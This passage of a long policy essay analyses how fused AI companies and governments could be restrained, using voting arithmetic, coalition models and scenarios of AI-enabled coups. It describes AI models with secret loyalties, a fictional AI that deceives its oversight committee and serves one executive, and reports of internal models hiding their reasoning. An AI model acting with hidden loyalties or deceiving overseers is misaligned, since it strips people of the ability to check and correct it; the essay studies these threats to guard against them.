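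DeepSeek's failed training runs on Huawei chips fit this argument, because officials pushed for a technical choice that engineers had to reverse. The evidence that researchers would leave en masse is weaker. A 2025 Hoover Institution study found that, of about 200 DeepSeek researchers, more than half had studied and worked only in China and about a quarter had spent time at an American institution. Many of them might stay after a takeover, especially if their pay didn't change. Chinese companies are only months behind American ones, and an unknown part of that gap is due to American chip controls.

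The Cairo Review names five conditions that could lead to harsher measures:

- an indispensable company resists official guidance
- a model contributes to a serious safety or political incident
- a war or crisis breaks out, for example over Taiwan
- the United States crosses a dangerous capability threshold while China still depends on private firms whose incentives differ from the state's
- companies move their compute or ownership abroad in ways that officials consider unacceptable

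Even then, it predicts tighter licensing and direct instructions before expropriation. Manus arguably met part of the fifth condition, and officials responded by blocking a sale.

No Chinese AI company has publicly refused its military as Anthropic refused the US Defense Department. The Cairo Review sees no evidence that Chinese AI companies are deeply involved in military work, but an unnamed American official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek was helping China's armed forces. Either way, outsiders can't tell whether a Chinese company could refuse military work. Quieter refusals seem to have worked for DeepSeek, which went back to Nvidia chips and kept its founder in control, but officials still got a company trying to build the best Chinese model.

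### One royal in charge of both sides

Abu Dhabi comes closer to complete fusion. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, a brother of the president of the United Arab Emirates, became national security adviser in 2016. He has also chaired G42, the country's main AI company; MGX, an investment fund that G42 and the state fund Mubadala set up in 2024; and the council that oversees Abu Dhabi's AI policy. He would therefore be responsible both for a request from the security services to G42 and for the company's decision on whether to refuse it.

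Gulf states have also bought into American frontier AI companies. The companies' announcements and the court filings in the bankruptcy of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, show these investments, among others:

| Gulf investor | Company | Investment |
|---|---|---|
| MGX (Abu Dhabi) | OpenAI | Joined rounds in October 2024 and March 2026 |
| MGX | Anthropic | Co-led a $30 billion round in February 2026 |
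| MGX | xAI | Joined rounds in December 2024 and January 2026 |
| Mubadala (Abu Dhabi) | Anthropic | Bought about $500 million of FTX's shares in 2024 |
| Qatar Investment Authority | Anthropic | Joined a $13 billion round in September 2025 |
| Humain (Saudi Arabia) | xAI | Invested $3 billion in early 2026, shortly before SpaceX bought xAI |

The announcements don't give the size of MGX's stakes, but they must be small. Anthropic's February round valued the company at $380 billion, and all the investors in it together bought about 8 per cent. A fund with a small part of that has little formal power, so its influence would come from the company's hope of more money later. In a July 2025 memo that Wired obtained, Dario Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek Gulf investment. He wanted it to be purely financial, but accepted that the prospect of future rounds could give investors some soft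 power.

So far the most effective check on G42 has come from the United States. American officials feared that G42 would pass technology to China, and the company needed American chips. It agreed to remove Huawei equipment and sell its Chinese investments. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and its president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips to G42.

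That check depends on American officials having no reason to be lenient with Abu Dhabi. In January 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that investors backed by Sheikh Tahnoon had signed a deal four days before Trump's inauguration to buy 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, for $500 million. The White House says there was no conflict of interest. Even if the payment influenced no decisions, it gave the President's family a financial tie to a man whose company needed the US government's permission to buy chips.

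Checks within the Emirates are much weaker. The national assembly is advisory, political parties are illegal, and critics can go to prison. The human rights activist Ahmed Mansoor has been in jail since 2017. No G42 or MGX executive is widely known to have publicly refused Sheikh Tahnoon, so there is little evidence of what would happen to one who did.

### Can engineers limit fusion elsewhere?

Engineers can limit state control only while the government needs them and they have somewhere else to go. About nine in ten residents of the Emirates are foreigners, so most of G42's researchers could probably leave. This may be one reason Abu Dhabi buys shares in American companies and hosts their data centres, since it couldn't easily build a comparable company by decree. China can make leaving harder by confiscating passports, but Chinese researchers in California who hear about this will hesitate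 to return.

This limit protects the quality of the work more than it protects the public. A government can keep its engineers by paying them well and not interfering with their research, and still decide how to use the model. The researchers may not object to that use, or may never find out about it.

The limit will probably also weaken as AI takes over more of the research. A government whose AI could continue the research without people, as OpenBrain's AI can in AI 2027, would have much less to fear from a walkout, and so less reason to stop at steering companies.

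## When shared control makes its members restrain one another

A government that owns its AGI project needs nobody else's permission to use the result. If a company owns the project and a government can forbid its launches, a plan goes ahead only when both favour it. Bostrom counts this "dual veto" among the advantages of leaving AGI to companies. He adds that a company is embedded in civil society, with its norms, laws and some transparency, whereas the security state would run a national project.

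The dual veto covers only what neither side can do alone. A company that can use a powerful model in secret doesn't need the government's consent, and a government that can buy a similar model elsewhere doesn't need the company's. Bostrom accepts the second problem, since if there are several AGI companies, one that refuses to build something harmful may lose the business to another. He therefore thinks anyone who wants both the government and the leading developer to have real influence has a reason to prefer one company, or very few. This fits what happened when Anthropic refused the Defense Department's terms and three competitors accepted them.

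Two of Bostrom's other suggestions could weaken the dual veto. If AI advances too fast for ordinary regulation, he thinks the company and the government may need to work closely together, perhaps with officials stationed inside the company. The officials would then understand what they were approving, but they might also come to see the company's plans as their own. He also wants political and economic elites to buy shares so that they will oppose a seizure of the company, but a senator with a large holding would also have a reason to approve a profitable model.

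### The arithmetic of a power grab

Suppose a board of ten gets an opportunity to seize power, and each member would back the attempt with probability *p* = 0.2, whatever the others do. Nobody knows the real probability, so these numbers are illustrative, and the results are useful only for comparing rules.

| Who has to agree | Formula | *p* = 0.2 | *p* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | *p* | 20% | 50% |
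| Both of two | *p*² | 4% | 25% |
| At least six of ten | Sum of C(10, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁻ᵏ for *k* = 6 to 10 | 0.6% | 38% |
| All ten | *p*¹⁰ | 0.00001% | 0.1% |
| Any one of ten | 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰ | 89% | 99.9% |
| Six of ten, but all ten act as one half the time | 0.5 × *p* + 0.5 × (the six-of-ten figure) | 10% | 44% |

In the six-vote formula, C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* members out of ten. There are 210 ways to pick six, and each has probability 0.2⁶ × 0.8⁴, so the chance of exactly six votes is about 0.55 per cent. Seven or more votes add less than 0.1 per cent.

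Majority voting works well here only because most members are unwilling. At *p* = 0.5 the board is more dangerous than two people who must both agree. At *p* = 0.6 the board would go ahead 63 per cent of the time, slightly more often than a single ruler with the same inclinations. People who have fought their way onto a board that controls superintelligence may well be more ambitious than average, so we can't safely assume that *p* is low.

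On the other hand, a real power grab would probably start as a plot, which is harder to organise than a vote. A plotter who needs five allies has to approach them privately, and anyone who refuses can warn the others. If each member has a 20% chance of agreeing, the chance that the first five all agree is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. Six willing members might therefore sit on the same board for years without finding out about each other. This protection would weaken if a plotter had an AI that could predict how each colleague would answer.

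A rule that lets any one member act alone is dangerous even if no member wants power. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group whose members all want what is best for everyone. If each member can launch a project on their own judgement, the project will go ahead more often than it should, because the most optimistic member decides. If every member of a joint board had a private copy of the model weights, the board would face this problem with each risky use of the model.

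The same effect explains why competition can weaken the dual veto. Suppose the government wants to go ahead with probability 0.2 and needs one willing company out of four, each of which would independently agree with probability 0.2. The chance that the government wants to go ahead and finds a partner is 0.2 × (1 − 0.8⁴), or about 12 per cent, compared with 4 per cent if there is only one company. This calculation leaves out the chance that a company that refuses will expose the plan. Forethought gives that possibility as one of its reasons for wanting several companies.

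In the last row of the table, the ten members share one interest half the time and then act as a single person. Those occasions contribute 10 percentage points of the risk, while independent votes contribute only about 0.3. Doubling the board to 20 members, with 11 votes needed, would lower the total only from 10.3 to 10.0 per cent. A government that wants a safer board should therefore worry more about what could give all its members the same interest than about the number of members.

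### Ten seats with fewer than ten wills

In *The Federalist 51*, a 1788 essay defending the proposed US Constitution, Madison tried to explain how the branches of a government could restrain one another. He wrote that each branch needs "a will of its own", so its members should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others and shouldn't depend on them for their pay. Each branch also needs the legal power to resist the others, and its members need a personal motive to use that power, so that ambition is "made to counteract ambition".

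A joint board would easily fail the test on appointments. Suppose the President chooses five of the ten members and can dismiss them, so they vote as he does, while the five executives still decide independently. To seize power, he needs only one executive to join him. If he and each executive have a 0.2 chance of supporting a seizure, the chance that it succeeds is 0.2 × (1 − 0.8⁵), or about 13 per cent, roughly 20 times the figure for ten independent members. The executives' independence hardly helps, because the President can approach each of them in turn.

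Requiring a majority of the officials and also a majority of the executives for each decision would help a lot. The President would then have to win over three executives, and the chance would fall to about 1.2 per cent. This rule puts the dual veto inside a single board, but it works only if the executives owe their positions to somebody other than the President. A President who can replace them can obtain both majorities. In AI 2027, the White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive.

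Pay also matters. If a company earns most of its money from government contracts, its executives depend on officials in roughly the way Madison warned against. Officials who expect jobs at the company after leaving government also depend on its executives.

Madison expected office-holders to defend their own branch because their importance depended on its powers. In *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006), the law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argue that political parties undermine this incentive, because a member of Congress usually gains more from the success of a President of the same party than from defending Congress as an institution. According to NYU Law Magazine's *Legal Paper Makes Waves*, Levinson and Pildes called it fantasy to expect Congress's institutional self-interest to restrain a President when one party controls both branches. They noted that one party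 had controlled the government more often than not since 1832.

Major investigations of the executive branch have mostly happened when the other party controlled at least one chamber of Congress. New America's *There is no separation of powers without divided government* lists Watergate, the Church Committee's 1975 investigation of domestic spying, and the Iran-Contra hearings. Each time, Democrats in Congress were investigating a Republican administration. The House also belonged to the other party when it impeached Bill Clinton in 1998 and Donald Trump in 2019 and 2021.

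Legislators do sometimes investigate an administration of their own party. In 1941 a Senate with a large Democratic majority let Harry Truman, a Democrat, investigate waste in the Roosevelt administration's defence contracts, and he did so vigorously. But when he asked about some huge, unexplained war plants in 1943, the Secretary of War told him they were part of a secret project and asked him to stop, which he did. The plants belonged to the Manhattan Project, so the same-party check that had worked on ordinary contractors failed on the project most like a national effort to build AGI.

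Levinson and Pildes also doubt that courts can restrain a president when Congress does not, since judges tend to uphold presidential actions that Congress has authorised or at least tolerated. They write that strongly independent judicial review "may be possible only when least necessary." Anthropic's victory in California is a partial counterexample, because the judge ruled against the administration while Republicans controlled Congress.

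Party labels are only a rough guide to who will object. The legal scholar Elinson argues that disagreements within parties also affect whether Congress can resist a President. These disagreements can prevent a hostile Congress from using its power. The blog post *party divisions and separation of powers* (2020) recounts how disputes among House Democrats delayed Trump's first impeachment inquiry for many months. Disagreements can also restrain a President whose own party controls Congress, as in July 2017, when three Republican senators voted with the Democrats to defeat Trump's attempt to repeal parts of Obama's health law.

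Likewise, ten board members from one party who disagree about AI might restrain each other better than five Democrats and five Republicans who all own shares in the company. Party quotas, like the four-seat limit in Sanders's bill, are therefore weak protection by themselves, especially since a President can usually find someone from the other party who agrees with him.

Levinson and Pildes suggest giving the minority party in Congress its own oversight tools, such as the power to issue subpoenas. An AI board could similarly let opposition legislators read its records. They couldn't outvote anyone, but they would have a strong political motive to look for misconduct and publicise it.

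### When members can expel one another

The voting figures assume that the same ten people stay on the board. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2008), in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*, study rulers who can expel each other and can't rely on promises not to. Each member has a fixed amount of power, and any group with more than half of the total can expel everyone else. The survivors then share the gains in proportion to their power, so each wants the other survivors to have as little power as possible.

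The members also look ahead. Before helping to expel somebody, each asks whether they would be next. With nearly equal power, the answer depends on the size of the group:

- One person is stable, since nobody is left to expel them.
- Two people are unstable, because the slightly stronger one has more than half the power and expels the other.
- Three are stable. Any two could expel the third, but the weaker of the two would then be expelled as well, so that person refuses to help.
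- Four, five and six are unstable, because three of them have enough power to expel the rest and know that they will be safe afterwards.
- Seven are stable. Three members have only about 43 per cent of the power, which is too little. Four, five or six could expel the others, but their group would then shrink to three, so those who would lose out refuse to join.

The next stable sizes are 15 and 31. Each is double the previous stable size plus one, because that is the smallest total membership in which a group of the previous stable size no longer has a majority.

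A board of ten nearly equal members would therefore shrink to seven, because seven members have about 70 per cent of the power and can expel the other three without fearing for their own places. They would expel the three strongest, since each remaining member has a larger share of the power among weaker colleagues. In this model, being slightly more powerful than your colleagues is therefore dangerous, but a member with more than half the power is safe, because they can expel everyone else and rule alone.

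Suppose, for example, that four members have 3, 4, 5 and 10 units of power. The strongest has 45 per cent of the total, but the other three together have a majority, with 12 of the 22 units, and none of them would hold more than half the power in the group that remained. They therefore expel the strongest. If that member had 13 units, it would hold more than half of the new total of 25, and the other three could do nothing.

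A stricter rule for expelling members can preserve a board of ten nearly equal members. If expulsion required more than two thirds of the power, the board would still shrink to seven. If it required more than three quarters, the board would be stable, because seven members would no longer have enough power to expel the other three, and any group of eight or nine would itself shrink to seven. This supports making it very hard to remove members, although the model's threshold refers to actual power, and a written rule matters only if somebody enforces it.

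A real board would break most of the model's assumptions:

- *No promise is binding.* If a statute fixes who sits on the board and courts enforce it, seven members can't simply dismiss three. A secret board whose disputes never reach a judge is much closer to the model.
- *Expelled members lose all their power.* A President whom a board expelled would still command the army. In November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Sam Altman, but nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was chief executive again within five days. Three of the four directors then left the board.
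- *Everyone knows how much power each member has, and it doesn't change.* Control over one new model could change it within a week, perhaps without the other members noticing.
- *Everyone looks ahead correctly.* In the 1920s Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev helped Stalin push Trotsky out of the Soviet leadership. By the end of 1926 Stalin had removed them both from the Politburo, with the help of Nikolai Bukharin, whom he removed in 1929.
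- *Members care only about their own share.* Some people would refuse to join a purge on principle, and others would join one out of loyalty to a friend or a party.

The exact group sizes therefore mean little for a real board. The model's most useful idea is that selfish people can protect one another if each needs the others as a defence against the rest. But members have no reason in the model to care about anyone outside the group, so people who can't safely expel each other could still agree to cancel an election.

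### What restraint depends on

Restraint depends first on each member having a separate source of power that they would keep if the others expelled them. The President would still have the executive branch, and a chief executive whose company remained independent would still have its staff, revenue and models. A chief executive whose company had already merged into a national project would have little more than a reputation. A member's power can also change over time. OpenAI's staff helped get its chief executive reinstated in 2023, but staff couldn't do this if AI had already replaced them.

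Members also need separate interests, meaning they gain from different outcomes of the same decision. An executive paid in shares and an official who wants economic growth before an election may both want to release a model early, even though they come from different institutions. The 1784 Board of Control had a similar weakness, since it restrained the East India Company's spending far better than its conquests. Madison's remedy was to include so many different interests that an unjust majority would be hard to form. Including allied governments could help, because a Dutch or Japanese member would gain little if an American faction took over the United States.

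The third requirement is shared information. Members can't object to a plan they haven't heard about, which is why the Oversight Committee in AI 2027 lets every member read the logs. Members also need staff who can interpret what they read. But wider access makes secrets easier to steal, so a board would have to decide how much security to give up for mutual supervision.

*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026), a paper on military AI, argues that seeing how a technology is used isn't enough to restrain particular uses, and that other high-risk fields rely on veto authority. In American medical research, for example, a hospital's ethics board can refuse to approve a study. International nuclear inspectors had no such veto over North Korea. They reported it for breaking its obligations in 1993 but couldn't stop its nuclear programme, and it tested a bomb in 2006.

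Finally, no member should be able to act alone. The US Air Force requires two officers to turn their keys together before a nuclear missile can launch. This stops one officer from launching alone, but the President can order a launch without anyone else's agreement. An AI project could have the same gap if it required two engineers to copy the weights but let one leader give the model any order. A member who had secretly made the AI loyal to himself could also ignore every voting rule.

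Hardware could enforce this requirement between countries. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a mutual veto in which AI chips need an operating licence, and each bloc of countries can disable much of the others' compute. A government couldn't escape the veto by ignoring a court or a treaty, as long as it couldn't tamper with the chips or build its own. The simplest version can't target particular uses of compute, so a country that wanted to stop one dangerous training run might also have to shut down hospitals' AI systems.

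A board can satisfy some of these requirements and still fail. Two members with separate armies and opposite interests will barely restrain each other if one can use the AI in secret. If every member has full information but all own the same shares, they may approve of a harmful decision.

### What vetoes cost

A veto can block good decisions as well as bad ones. Suppose a proposal is good, and each member would independently back it with probability 0.9. A single ruler approves it 90 per cent of the time, and two people who must both agree approve it 81 per cent of the time. A board of ten that needs six votes approves it 99.8 per cent of the time. Requiring all ten votes makes it almost impossible for the board to agree on a power grab, but the board then approves the good proposal only 35 per cent of the time.

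If any one member can spoil a project, the decision falls to the most pessimistic member instead of the most optimistic. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same problem in reverse, because the project will fail more often than it should even if everybody means well.

What happens when the board can't agree also matters. If the 6–4 vote on Agent-4 in AI 2027 had needed to be unanimous, neither side would have won. The model would then have been shut down if it needed fresh approval to keep running, but if the board had to approve a shutdown, a single member could have kept a dangerous model running. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* requires approval to go ahead, so a deadlocked board would stop the project.

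A board that needs everyone's consent to act may do serious harm by waiting, for example while another country's AI is attacking the power grid. The board could let one person take defensive measures for a few hours and require the others to approve anything longer, but an ambitious leader would interpret "defensive" broadly.

Madison was wary of an absolute veto even for a President. He thought its holder might lack the firmness to use it on ordinary occasions and might "perfidiously" abuse it on extraordinary ones. Such abuse had already occurred in the nobles' parliament of Poland-Lithuania, where from 1652 a single deputy could end a session and cancel everything it had passed. Foreign powers, including Russia and Prussia, paid deputies to do so. During the thirty-year reign of Augustus III, only one session passed any laws. By 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided up the whole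 country.

An AI board with a veto for every member would give outsiders a similar opportunity. A rival government or company could block its decisions by bribing or blackmailing just one member. A member could also threaten to block an urgent safety measure until the others agreed to something unrelated, such as a contract for the member's own company.

One compromise is to let several members block a decision together but let no member block one alone, as in Bostrom's remote switch for data centres. With ten members and a rule that any three can block, a power grab needs eight votes. If each member backs it with probability *p* = 0.2, it has about a 0.008 per cent chance of passing, while a good proposal that each member backs with probability 0.9 still passes 93 per cent of the time. This looks much better than unanimity on both counts, but the calculation again assumes that members vote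 independently, and a President who controls three seats can block any decision alone.

Another compromise is to act first and allow vetoes later. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty under which a technical body would maintain the limits on AI research and development. Each government on the treaty's Executive Council could veto the body's decisions, but some changes could take effect for a limited time before they needed the council's approval. The technical body could then respond quickly to a new danger, and a single government could still restore the old limit when that period ended.

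## How one member can capture a joint board

Voting rules restrain the members of a joint board only if the AI does what the board decides. If it obeys one member instead, that member can get their way even after losing a vote. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes three ways this could happen. AI systems could be openly loyal to the head of an institution or secretly loyal to somebody, or a few people could have sole use of the most capable systems.

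The argument assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts at planning strategy, hacking, persuading people and designing weapons. Today even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, who can stop him if enough of them refuse to cooperate. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but mature democracies rarely have them, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. A leader whose AI could do the jobs of soldiers, officials and workers would no longer have to persuade them.

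### AI openly loyal to an office-holder

An AI system has to take orders from someone, and the heads of institutions can legitimately claim that role. Forethought imagines a company that replaces its senior engineers with an AI that follows any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits as well, but managers argue that these would harm productivity. Whoever commands the AI can then order things that the engineers might have refused to do, even though nobody planned a coup. In a crisis, an army might similarly buy robots that obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which takes priority.

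A joint board helps most against open loyalty, because its members can read the Spec and see who is at the top. Under the committee's rules in AI 2027, the other members can overrule a chief executive's order to the AI if they hear about it in time.

But the board's rules cover only its own project. If the armed forces run a version of the AI with a separate chain of command, a President could have one vote in ten on the board and still command the military systems alone. Forethought proposes dividing control of military AI so that nobody could direct enough of it to stage a coup. Different officers could each command a small group of systems, or any large operation could require approval from several officials. It also proposes that militaries use AI from several independent projects, which becomes impossible once the government has merged them.

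A leader can also turn open authority into hidden authority by ordering the AI to make its successors secretly loyal to him. Kokotajlo and colleagues think this probably wouldn't be illegal, so training the AI to follow the law might not prevent it. The committee's ban on unapproved changes to future AIs' goals forbids this, but it can't undo changes already made.

### Secret loyalties

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, says that developers can already train simple secret loyalties into models with public weights, and that auditors who can only question such a model from outside may miss them. It also mentions a commercial frontier model that consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. That model sounds like Grok 4, which users caught searching for Elon Musk's posts in July 2025. His company, xAI,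 said the model had been trying to match the company's position, and changed the model's instructions. Users could see the searches, so this was much weaker than a secret loyalty. But if xAI's explanation is right, a model can start to favour its owner without anyone telling it to.

Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* lists two basic questions as open: whether researchers can detect a loyalty by studying a model's internal workings, and whether they can remove it. Some loyalties might produce one fixed action in response to one trigger, while others might lead the model to look constantly for ways to help its master. A board would find the second kind especially hard to guard against, because the model could help one member through thousands of small pieces of advice.

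A joint board brings together people who have reasons to check AI models for different loyalties. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that the US executive branch has every incentive to catch a model that favours its developer, but none to look for one that favours the executive branch. It adds that every institution able to evaluate frontier models is part of the executive branch, although private assessors are a partial exception. Company executives on a joint board could look for models that favour the executive branch if they had their own experts and the President couldn't dismiss them.

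The board's members would also need an AI they could trust to help with the inspection. Forethought warns that if a merged project has the only frontier AI, nobody outside it will understand the latest techniques well enough to check it. The project's own audits would be unreliable because the AIs conducting them might share the loyalty. Separate companies with similar abilities could use their AIs to monitor one another. When a government merges rivals under a joint board, it therefore gives the members more reason to check the AI but removes their best independent means of doing so.

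If a government merges the companies anyway, Forethought prefers a public-private partnership to nationalization. It also wants legislators, courts and ideally allied countries to oversee the project, and it wants rules that stop any one official from having too much power within it.

### Exclusive access

A person with sole use of the best AI could gain power even if the AI had no hidden goals, because they would get better advice than their opponents on elections, legal loopholes and alliances. Forethought expects access to narrow within companies as well as between them, because companies will restrict dangerous models and AI will replace many of the researchers who now need to use them. A chief executive could still demand unmonitored access to be more productive or to reduce legal liability, and a head of state could cite national security.

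Giving all board members the same access and letting them read one another's logs removes any one member's advantage over the rest, but the board as a whole keeps its advantage over everyone outside it. Members who can't safely expel one another, as in the coalition model, could still use the AI together against the public.

Forethought would give different people access to different AI abilities. It would normally share strategic advice widely, so that opponents could get it too. The people who secure critical systems would get hacking abilities first. Very few people would be able to use AI for weapons research, but several government bodies would oversee that use.

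Some evidence already suggests that insiders can use more powerful models than outsiders can. In November 2026, Madison Mills of Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen sources described internal debates and said many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. One unreleased version of Claude had already helped an Anthropic mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old.

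People at OpenAI and Anthropic were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only or stop training new ones. Some thought the companies could keep the models themselves and sell outsiders more limited products for business, science and mathematics. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it was also responsible for how it used models itself. It added that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

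Mills doesn't suggest that anyone is using these models to seize power, or that only a few executives can use them. Two competing companies have them, which also limits what either could do alone. But keeping models internal for safety reasons would widen the gap that Forethought worries about. A company that never plans to share a model has little reason to start the voluntary review in the White House's June order, so officials could know less about the most important models than about any others.

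### A board that arrives too late

In October 2025 Alex Kastner wrote the AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a variation on AI 2027 that combines secret loyalties with exclusive access. OpenBrain's chief executive hopes that AI will cure cancer and perhaps death. He fears that the government will nationalize his company or regulate it out of existence, and he likes being in control. He alone can use a model that never refuses a request, so he can act without asking his engineers to join a plot.

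| Time in the story | Who formally decides | Whom the leading AI serves |
|---|---|---|
| July 2027 | The chief executive | OpenBrain |
| August 2027 | The chief executive | Secretly, the chief executive |
| Late 2027 | The Oversight Committee, which reports to the President | Secretly, the chief executive |
| Early 2028 | The committee, with rival chief executives who think they share power | Secretly, the chief executive |
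| After the 2028 election | A new President, with the chief executive as special adviser | The chief executive |

The President creates the committee by executive order after an adviser compares AI hackers to nuclear weapons. Company decisions now go to a vote, and the chief executive loses his special access. Some members consider taking more power, but the AI talks them out of it by exaggerating the risks. An outside observer would probably conclude that the committee was working, since it had reduced the chief executive's authority and nobody had attempted a coup.

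The government then gives OpenBrain its rivals' compute. The rivals' chief executives distrust the head of OpenBrain and insist on using their own AIs to check for hidden loyalties. The checks find nothing, and officials attribute the remaining suspicion to envy. Meanwhile, OpenBrain's AI advises everyone but gives the company's head and his allies better help.

A politician with close ties to the chief executive wins the 2028 election and appoints him special adviser. The chief executive gradually replaces the President's other advisers with people loyal to himself. He could probably stage a military coup, but he doesn't need one. Kastner compares him to a shogun, with the President as a powerless emperor. China's diplomats settle matters with him before the two presidents meet to shake hands.

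In this story, the board's votes decide nothing important, however many members it has. In the earlier example, the chance of a power grab was only 0.6 per cent with ten independent members, but if the chief executive can act before the board exists, it is 20 per cent, the chance that he alone would seize power. If three insiders each have such an opportunity and the same 20 per cent chance of taking it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 per cent.

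### How plausible is the story?

Kastner assumes that developers can give an AI the goals they want, but that nobody can reliably check which goals it has. One company and one country must also be well ahead, and the chief executive must be willing to seize power.

Kastner admits that the assumptions about goals are in tension. If nobody can check the AI's goals, the chief executive can't be sure that it is loyal to him, because a loyal AI would look the same from outside as one that is using him and will turn on him later. He would need to be unreasonably confident to go ahead, which might deter some people.

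The Axios report supports the claim that checking is difficult, because Mills's sources say the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or misrepresent it. But this also casts doubt on the claim that developers can choose a model's goals, because they would presumably have trained this behaviour out if they could. The assumption of a single leader also looks doubtful while both Anthropic and OpenAI have such strong models.

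The AI Futures Project team's guesses at the chance that a chief executive will use AI to become dictator range from 2 to 20 per cent, assuming AI itself doesn't take over. If the chance of an AI takeover were 30 per cent, these figures would be multiplied by 0.7, giving 1.4 to 14 per cent overall. The guesses cover any method a chief executive might use, so the exact events of Kastner's story are much less likely. The figures would be higher if they included takeovers by small groups.

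Some commenters on the post doubted that a loyal AI would be enough. One argued that slightly biased media and quiet sabotage of rivals might multiply the chief executive's odds of becoming dictator by ten at most, which would raise a 1 in 1,000 chance to only about 1 in 100. The same commenter doubted that TikTok could ever have put a pro-Chinese candidate in power.

Kastner replied that the AI could tailor its influence to each person, and that the chief executive would already have prestige. The reader then accepted that the plan would probably work if the AI were as good at politics as AI 2027 supposes. So they mostly disagreed about how politically skilled AI could become. Another reader pointed out that there is much more evidence that media can nudge large groups than that an AI could persuade a particular person to do a particular thing. The chief executive might need the AI to persuade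 a handful of senators or generals in this way.

Another objection was that an AI with a secret loyalty has to be good at deceiving its overseers, and might deceive the chief executive too. This makes the plot more dangerous for the chief executive without making the board any safer.

In other comments on the AI Futures Project's site, readers asked for different versions of the story, including one with better security against insiders and one with a power struggle inside the committee. A version with two or three equally capable companies would be closest to the situation in 2026. Rivals could then use equally capable models to inspect OpenBrain's AI.

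### A president who uses formal command

A President could capture a board without any secret plan. As Kokotajlo and colleagues explain, he could argue that, as commander-in-chief, he should command the military's AIs. If developers had rushed those AIs into service and trained them mainly to follow orders, they might obey any that weren't flagrantly illegal. He could then use them for a coup or to gain a political advantage over his opponents.

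The President and the chief executive could each use the other as an excuse to seize power. Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine the chief executive telling himself that he must act before the President makes the AIs personally loyal to him. The President tells himself that nobody elected the chief executive, so he should restore democratic authority with an executive order and work out a longer-term solution later. Both fears are reasonable, which makes it easier for either man to justify a power grab.

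The chief executive in Kastner's story has to act before the board takes away his special access, but a President can wait until the board exists, especially if it reports to him. He can then replace officials with AIs that follow his instructions. Forethought notes that governments often have legal powers they don't fully use because they lack staff. With cheap AI labour, a President could watch far more people and prosecute his opponents for offences that officials normally ignore. In one of Forethought's examples, a head of state puts all frontier AI under a new agency, keeps the best systems for himself, wins landslide elections and eventually dissolves the legislature.

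A board could make capture by one member harder by agreeing on rules before a crisis. Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest training military AIs to follow their best interpretation of the law, or to stay out of a constitutional crisis and leave it to human soldiers. Forethought warns that people may not trust an AI to decide whether its commander's order is legal. But if the board had already approved such a rule, a President who wanted to change it would have to persuade the other members or openly override them. Overriding them openly would at least give the public some warning, whereas the chief executive in Kastner's account gives none.

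### What a board can still inspect

The AI Futures Project thinks a sufficiently concerned government could stop chief executives from making AIs personally loyal to them, and that this would be considerably easier than preventing AIs from developing harmful goals of their own. The project would start with early transparency about what happens inside the companies. It wants tamper-proof oversight of all employees by the time AIs can hide their goals and shape their successors. It also suggests that powerful models should have to follow the Spec even when only the company uses them.

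Kastner adds that a chief executive is less likely to take over if making AI safe requires a government-coordinated slowdown, because officials would probably already be watching the company's internal work. This seems right about a chief executive, but if those officials all answer to the President, their early oversight could make a presidential takeover easier.

Kastner's committee forms at about the same time as the one in AI 2027 and looks much like it. The main difference is that in Kastner's story somebody has already changed the AI. Members of either committee couldn't tell whether this had happened by reading their rules or counting their votes.

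A new board would have to investigate how the company trained its existing models. Forethought recommends that companies take a digital fingerprint of each model immediately after training and store it in several places, so that people can later check whether anyone has altered the weights. A fingerprint wouldn't reveal a loyalty that the model acquired during training. To find one, auditors would need the training data, the code and a record of who changed it.

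If those records are missing, or one member controls them, the board may have to return to an older model that it has better reason to trust. OpenBrain does something similar in AI 2027 when it builds Safer-1 from the early training of Agent-2, giving up its lead over China. Another board might keep using a model it couldn't check rather than lose its lead. Forethought wants safeguards in place before AI can meaningfully help with a coup, while people can still inspect the systems that will build the next ones.

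## What legislatures, courts, staff and voters can still refuse

People outside a fused company and government can restrain it by withholding something it needs or by exposing what it does. They matter most when internal checks have failed, for example because everyone on a joint board wants the same thing or because the AI secretly serves one member.

### Does fusion cost citizens leverage?

One argument against fusion is that it takes leverage away from citizens. The argument assumes that citizens gain when they can set a company and a government against each other, that they can't do this once the two no longer act separately, and that they then know too little, or have too little to withhold, to resist the combined body by themselves.

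The first premise is easiest to see when a company refuses the state on its customers' behalf. In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order telling Apple to write software that would help unlock an iPhone used by a dead gunman. Apple fought the order in public, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way in. Customers who worried about surveillance had an ally with the money and lawyers to resist the government. Likewise, a citizen whom a company harms can complain to a regulator.

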